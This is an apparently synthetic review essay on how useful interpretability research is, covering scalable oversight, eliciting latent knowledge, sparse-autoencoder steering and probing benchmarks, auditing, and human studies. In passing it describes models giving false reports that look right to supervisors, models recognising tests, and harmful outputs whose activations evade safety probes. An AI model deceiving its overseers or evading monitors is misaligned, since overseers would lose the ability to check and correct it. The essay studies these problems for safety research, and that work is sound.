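Weak-to-strong generalization is a partial exception. Burns and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI trained a strong model on labels from a much weaker one, as a stand-in for people supervising a model more capable than they are. The strong model often did better than its supervisor. In a side experiment, the team used probes to test whether this training had made the correct answers easier to read from the model's activations. The probes helped explain the result, which was based only on comparing accuracy scores.

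More recent work follows the same pattern. *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), by Engels and colleagues, rates models by whether they win games in which a weaker overseer tries to catch a stronger opponent, including a debate and a search for hidden flaws in code. Engels also does interpretability research, and Nguyen and colleagues cite him for showing that some language model features are more complicated than a single direction.

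Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, address the risk that people at AI companies will stop understanding their code because AI systems now write so much of it. They propose that independent auditors regularly ask the responsible staff to explain a piece of work without help from AI. If the staff could not, development of that work would stop until they could. Staff would need a deep understanding of the work's design and of how the code behaves, but only the level of understanding usual in the industry for model internals and the root causes of a model's behaviour. The proposal is designed around the current limits of interpretability.

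These five papers support the hypothesis that scalable oversight draws little on interpretability. In four of them, the method would work without any knowledge of the model's internals, and in the fifth, probes were an addition to the method. Five papers are too few to show how often the wider literature cites interpretability, and some oversight papers may mention it as background.

Bodkin and colleagues say that scalable oversight research such as Kenton's has made progress in limited settings, but that no frontier company has documented using these methods in production. If oversight researchers rarely borrow from interpretability, that therefore doesn't mean interpretability is rarely used in practice, where it may be ahead of scalable oversight.

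### Latent knowledge

The main link between interpretability and scalable oversight is eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report information it has even when its supervisors cannot check the answer. Researchers at the Alignment Research Center posed the problem in 2021 with an example like this one. A model guards a vault, and a thief replaces the diamond inside with a screen showing a picture of it. The model's activations might contain the information that the diamond is gone, but if people trained the model by rewarding answers that looked right on camera, it may report that the diamond is safe.

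The problem belongs to scalable oversight, and the best-known attempt to solve it belongs to interpretability. Burns and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, trained a probe to identify true statements without telling it which statements were true. They turned each question into two statements, x⁺ with the answer "yes" and x⁻ with the answer "no", and recorded the model's activations on both. The probe gives each statement a probability p of being true, and training minimises

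[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second is small when one of them is close to 0, which stops the probe from giving every statement a probability of 50%. A probability of 0.9 for "yes" and 0.1 for "no" gives 0 + 0.01, whereas 0.5 for both gives 0 + 0.25. The hope was that truth would be one of the few properties of a sentence that are consistent in this way, so a supervisor could find it without knowing any answers.

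Unfortunately, many other properties behave in the same way. Farquhar and colleagues (2023) showed that a probe could satisfy the formula perfectly with an arbitrary feature. When they added a fictional character's opinion to each text, the probe could identify what the character thought. This matters for oversight because a probe that tracks what a person would believe is useless when people are wrong, and a supervisor who cannot check the answers has no way to tell which property the probe has found.

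Later researchers made the problem easier to study by training models, called model organisms, to give systematically wrong answers in some contexts. Because the researchers knew the right answers, they could test whether probes still found them. Such tests can show that a probe works on questions with known answers, but they don't establish that it works on questions nobody can answer.

As with lie detection, how much interpretability seems to contribute depends on how this work is classified. The weak-to-strong paper draws on the 2022 paper, which counts as outside use only if research on latent knowledge is classed as interpretability rather than oversight. The two areas also share researchers. Collin Burns led both papers, and Zachary Kenton worked on the critique by Farquhar and colleagues before the debate study. In this case, people who already knew both fields carried the ideas between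 them, which is weaker evidence of influence than unconnected researchers adopting a method from a paper.

### Why uptake differs

Lack of access to model weights limits who can do this work. Nguyen and colleagues could probe Llama because its developer had released the weights, and they used an SAE that an interpretability company offered as a service. Outside evaluators of closed models often cannot do either. But access explains little of the difference between the two agendas. Many of the main oversight papers came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, whose researchers could have looked inside their own models if they had thought it useful.

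Timing explains more, since Bowman and colleagues published in 2022, before SAEs worked on large language models. The tools were ready when evaluators found that models were recognizing tests, and they needed the tools urgently because their existing tests were becoming less useful. Still, oversight papers from 2025 and 2026 did not use the tools, even though they were available.

Shared staff cannot be the whole explanation either. Anthropic's interpretability researchers seem to have done much of the work in its system cards, so some of that uptake is collaboration between colleagues. But although Engels, Burns and Kenton all knew interpretability methods well, their main oversight results relied on answers and scores.

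The difference between the two problems probably matters most. An evaluator wants to learn about a particular model, such as whether it behaves well only because it recognises a test, and even an imperfect probe can provide useful additional evidence. An oversight researcher wants a method that can supervise models in general, often by supplying their training signal, which is much harder to do with a probe. Nguyen and colleagues cite work showing that models can produce harmful output with activations that evade safety probes, and training a model to satisfy a probe could reward this evasion. Debate avoids this problem by making the model's reasoning public, but it relies on the judge to recognise persuasive false arguments.

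## Judging usefulness by decisions and comparisons with simpler methods

A citation shows that a researcher had some reason to mention a finding. Two questions measure usefulness more directly: what somebody decided because of the finding, and whether a simpler method would have worked as well. These questions take more effort to answer than counting citations, but the answers have already changed how some interpretability researchers spend their time.

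### Decisions that depend on an insight

Orgad and colleagues call interpretability work actionable only if it leads to decisions outside interpretability that people would not otherwise have made. For example, a hospital's engineers might use activation patching and find that a diagnostic model relies too heavily on patients' demographics. The work is actionable if this finding leads them to retrain the model, but not if they had already planned to retrain it.

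The framework places work on two scales, concreteness and validation. Concreteness is how precisely someone has specified the action, from a remark that a finding "could inform safety research" to exact instructions. Validation is how much evidence there is that the action helps, from none to a systematic evaluation of results outside interpretability.

The 2021 lookup-table paper, which recommended no particular action, is low on both scales. Orgad and colleagues rate a 2025 study by Zhao, Yin and Durrett of retrieval heads, the parts of a language model that fetch information from long texts, as concrete but not validated. It is one of a group of papers that propose specific improvements to training or deployment without testing them. Schut and colleagues (2025) are high on both scales. They extracted new chess concepts from the superhuman chess program AlphaZero and showed that human players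 could learn them. Orgad and colleagues give no example of a vague action with strong evidence behind it, presumably because nobody can test an action until someone has specified it.

The definition is hard to apply, since nobody observes what would have happened without the insight. Orgad and colleagues give their highest rating to Anthropic's use of activations in auditing Claude Sonnet 4.5, but Anthropic might have changed its training in the same way without looking at activations. Another of their examples is a system that used uncertainty estimates to decide which questions needed a different method, and matched GPT-4 at up to 98% lower cost. They acknowledge in an appendix that the system does not use interpretability techniques directly.

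In a better example, Agia and colleagues (2025) used influence functions, which estimate how much each training example affects a model, to find demonstrations that made a robot perform worse. They achieved state-of-the-art results with 33% of the original training data.

NLP researchers who answered the 2024 survey had asked for more actionable work. At the 2025 ICML workshop, 21.8% of submissions were flagged by at least one reviewer as not actionable enough. This figure is a weak measure of how often researchers get the work they asked for, because a single reviewer's flag is enough for a paper to count. If three reviewers read each paper independently and each flagged 8% of what they read, about 22% of papers would receive a flag, so most reviewers could have been satisfied with most papers. However, the share of papers that would be flagged is probably higher for interpretability research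 in general, because people submitted to this workshop thinking their work was actionable.

### Steering with sparse autoencoders

Orgad and colleagues want researchers to compare interpretability methods with prompting and fine-tuning, not only with one another. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) illustrate the need, because researchers put a great deal of effort into them before making many such comparisons.

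In April 2024, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team said its two main goals were to scale SAEs to larger models and to do more basic science on them. That year Anthropic also released a chatbot that brought the Golden Gate Bridge into its answers because researchers had amplified one SAE feature. Mosbach and colleagues' citation graph ends in 2023, too early to capture this growth in interest in SAEs, so the evidence of attention comes from how teams spent their time.

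Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, tested whether SAEs are a good way to steer a model. They took 500 concepts from a public list of SAE features and gave two versions of Google's open model Gemma 2 ordinary instructions, such as a request for travel advice. Each method had to make the answer include the concept. Another language model then rated the answer from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

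score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

An answer rated 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5. An answer that praises the bridge but doesn't address the question scores 0, because a zero on any rating makes the whole score zero.

The team also tested how well each method could detect a concept in a text. The table shows average scores, with a dash if a method does not apply. Difference in means, which Anthropic used on its sleeper agents, works by subtracting average activations.

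| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| Representation fine-tuning (LoReFT) | 0.741 | – |
| Fine-tuning a small set of added weights (LoRA) | 0.615 | – |
| ReFT-r1, the team's new method | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference in means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE, feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |
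| Counting words | – | 0.914 |

Telling the model to include the concept beat the SAE on 94.5% of concepts, with ties counted as half. Using labelled examples to choose the best feature greatly improved the SAE's detection score, but only to about the score from counting words.

Interpretability as a whole did better than SAEs. Difference in means was the best detector, and representation fine-tuning, which Orgad and colleagues say interpretability findings inspired, came second at steering. Seven of the eight researchers had helped create representation fine-tuning, so they had an interest in its success, but they reported that prompting beat it.

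The comparison may be somewhat unfair to SAEs. Wu and colleagues attribute the poor results at least partly to the features' automated labels, which they say often describe particular words and miss more abstract ideas.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, tested that explanation by labelling features with the tags that users of the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange give their posts. For example, a feature that is active in posts tagged "baseball" and rarely elsewhere gets the label "baseball". With these labels, SAE steering scored about as high as LoRA had in AxBench.

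This is good evidence that the old labels had hidden some of what SAEs can do, but it doesn't make SAEs the better choice for steering. Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the 50 best matches between features and tags in each forum, whereas a user would want to choose the concept. They took the LoRA score from AxBench, which used different concepts. Their own labels seem to have been easier, since prompting also scored higher on them. Prompting still beat the SAEs, despite the claim in the paper's subtitle that SAEs can outperform simple baselines. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering as a controlled form of damage to the model and consider it more useful for research than for products.

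### Why Google DeepMind gave SAEs lower priority

In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at DeepMind tested SAEs on a practical problem, detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. They thought SAEs might do better on unfamiliar prompts, because a classifier that uses a few meaningful features should be less likely to learn accidental patterns than a probe that uses all of a layer's activations.

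They trained both kinds of classifier on 4,046 prompts, some disguised with jailbreaks, which are additions meant to defeat a model's safeguards. They tested them on 3,850 prompts from other sources, with jailbreaks not seen in training. Ordinary linear probes were nearly perfect even on these unfamiliar prompts. A classifier with a single SAE feature could not fit the training data. A classifier with about 20 features did well on familiar prompts but clearly worse than the probes on unfamiliar ones. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

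The researchers also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations. These probes did worse than probes trained on the original activations, which suggests that the SAE had discarded some information about harmful intent.

SAEs did help the team clean its data. They revealed formatting differences between the harmful and harmless examples, such as prompts that ended in brackets, which a classifier could have exploited. Removing them may also have helped the linear probes and so biased the comparison slightly against SAEs.

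Smith and colleagues decided to give basic research on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) lower priority but kept SAEs as a tool. They speculated that the field had over-invested in SAEs. They wrote that their probing results were "not enough to pivot on their own" and also cited negative results from other studies, including AxBench and *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared classifiers on 113 tasks, such as judging whether a name belongs to a basketball player. SAEs sometimes outperformed simpler methods on individual datasets, but adding them to a set of those methods gave no consistent improvement. Rajamanoharan and Nanda worked on both this study and Smith and colleagues' DeepMind project, so the two are not fully independent.

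Newer SAEs reconstruct a model's activations more accurately. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers' summary of the probing study, also warns that this measure of progress may be a poor guide to usefulness on other tasks.

DeepMind's decision would not count as an action under Orgad and colleagues' definition, because it concerned interpretability research itself. Citation counts could also easily give the wrong impression of it. AxBench cites earlier SAE papers to explain the method it criticises, and each citation adds to the apparent influence of SAEs.

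### What defenders say SAEs are for

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* that these comparisons tested SAEs on the wrong kind of task. In steering and detection, the researcher names a concept in advance. They say SAEs are more useful when the researcher doesn't know which concept to look for, because an SAE produces a list of candidates. For example, a researcher can train an SAE on news headlines and test which of its features predict how many people click.

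This distinction fits most of the results. It also makes sense that SAEs do worse on known concepts, since models are trained to follow prompts and an SAE's features contain no more information than the activations it compresses. But SAEs are not necessarily the best tool for discovery. Kantamneni and colleagues found that simple methods did about as well as SAEs at finding an accidental pattern in a dataset, which is a discovery task. In AuditBench, where the agent did not know which behaviour to look for, tools that only varied the prompts led to the most successful audits.

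An SAE's list of candidates may also be incomplete. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested SAEs on artificial data built from known features, and the SAEs recovered only 9% of them. Real activations may differ from this data, but researchers cannot run the same check on a real model because nobody knows its true features.

Samuel Marks, who led the auditing game study, objected to DeepMind's test for another reason. He argued in a discussion of the results that even a perfect SAE might not have won, because a classifier that uses few concepts does not necessarily work better on unfamiliar data. He would rather have a person inspect the features and decide which ones the classifier may use.

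Marks's example is a classifier that predicts people's professions from short biographies and has learned to rely on gender. Someone who can identify the gender features could remove them without collecting new data that separates gender from profession. Marks attributes only about 35% of interpretability's expected value to finding problems nobody had anticipated, and he considers this kind of oversight more valuable. However, he acknowledges that deleting gendered words also works well here. Supporting the argument therefore requires a harder case in which a simple fix fails.

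Another commenter in the discussion suggested testing whether SAE features predict what the model will do, such as whether it will refuse a request. The model's concept of harm may differ slightly from the one in a labelled dataset. An SAE that captured the model's concept would do worse than the simpler method in DeepMind's comparison but still be useful for understanding the model.

### Whether safety work needs interpretability

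If a simple method beats an SAE, the result may count against SAEs or against interpretability in general, depending partly on whether the simple method is itself considered interpretability. Most researchers consider linear probing part of interpretability, so by their definition DeepMind's result shows one interpretability method outperforming another. Marks disagrees when the probe serves only as a classifier, because its users learn whether a prompt is harmful but nothing about how the model works. By his definition, the result suggests that interpretability is less necessary than its supporters had thought. He draws a similar lesson from his own auditing game, where searching the training data by meaning proved a good alternative to SAEs.

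Barez and colleagues ask whether understanding how models work makes them safer. They say it is unclear whether current mechanistic methods are suitable for the serious failures that behavioural methods handle poorly, and they list when mechanistic understanding is necessary as an open problem. One risk they identify is that this research uses time and money that could have gone to other safety work.

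Whether interpretability is more useful than simpler methods probably depends on the task. Detecting harmful prompts required access to activations but no explanation of them, and the best AuditBench audits required neither. But stopping Claude Sonnet 4.5 from recognizing that it was being tested did depend on interpretability. One participant in the DeepMind discussion agreed that methods without access to a model's internals can often explain its behaviour today, but thought this might change.

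### Testing explanations on people

Many explanation methods are meant to help a person, such as a doctor deciding whether to trust a diagnosis, and testing whether they do requires experiments with people. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025) worked with a professional librarian to find 18,254 papers with keywords related to explainability or interpretability. Only 253 contained terms suggesting that people had helped to evaluate a method, and 128 of those, or 0.7% of all the papers found, reported some kind of human study.

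The exact percentage depends on the search terms, because a paper could describe a human study in other words. But even if the search had missed nine out of ten such studies, the true share would be only about 7%. It is therefore much safer to conclude that human studies are rare than that fewer than 1% of papers include one.

Some of the 18,254 papers may not need a human study. Researchers can test an explanation of a circuit by intervening on the model, and a person's opinion of it would add little. Orgad and colleagues make the related point that an explanation can be accurate without being understandable. The low share of papers with human studies is a problem mainly for papers that claim to help users.

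People may like an explanation and still make no better decisions with it. Orgad and colleagues cite evidence that explanations do not reliably improve performance, and they want human studies to measure whether explanations help people decide better or faster.

A 2024 competition organised by Casper and colleagues came closer to this standard. They planted backdoors, hidden triggers that change a model's output, in image-recognition networks and measured how often people could identify the triggers with interpretability tools. People succeeded 49% of the time, significantly more often than with attribution methods. The correct answers were known, so the result did not depend on whether people liked the explanations. But attribution is itself an interpretability method, so the comparison doesn't show whether people could have done as well without any interpretability tool.

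### The case for exploratory work

People who value exploratory research worry that requiring immediate use would stop projects whose value becomes clear only later. Their usual example is "Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories" by Geva and colleagues, which had no demonstrated use in 2021, so a reviewer who required one would have had to reject it.

The sequence of events fits the claim that this paper led to methods for editing facts. Meng, Bau and colleagues published one such method in 2022 and another for editing many facts at once in 2023, and Orgad and colleagues describe the 2022 method as using the lookup-table idea. But Orgad and colleagues have a stake in this account, because Geva is the last author of their paper and Orgad helped develop one of the later editing methods.

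It is also uncertain how much the later work depended on the 2021 paper. The 2022 team did its own research on where GPT models store facts, and might have arrived at a similar method without the lookup-table idea. Two of its members, Bau and Yonatan Belinkov, were already interpretability researchers, so this was uptake within the same field. Orgad and colleagues describe targeted repairs to models as "not yet fully practical". The example is good evidence that an exploratory finding can influence a method, but weaker evidence that anyone outside research has benefited.

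Their second example is research on induction heads, the parts of a language model that continue repeated patterns. This research influenced the design of Mamba, an alternative to the architecture that most language models use. Gu and Dao, who created Mamba, work on model architectures, so this example is closer than the first to the use outside the field that critics ask for.

Neither example shows that exploratory work should be exempt from judgement indefinitely. The first editing method appeared about a year after the lookup-table paper, so a rule that allowed three years would have been fair to that paper. Both examples are successes that people remember, so they can't show how many exploratory papers led to nothing useful. Someone could find out by counting how many of the exploratory interpretability papers from a given year had led to a tested action five years later.
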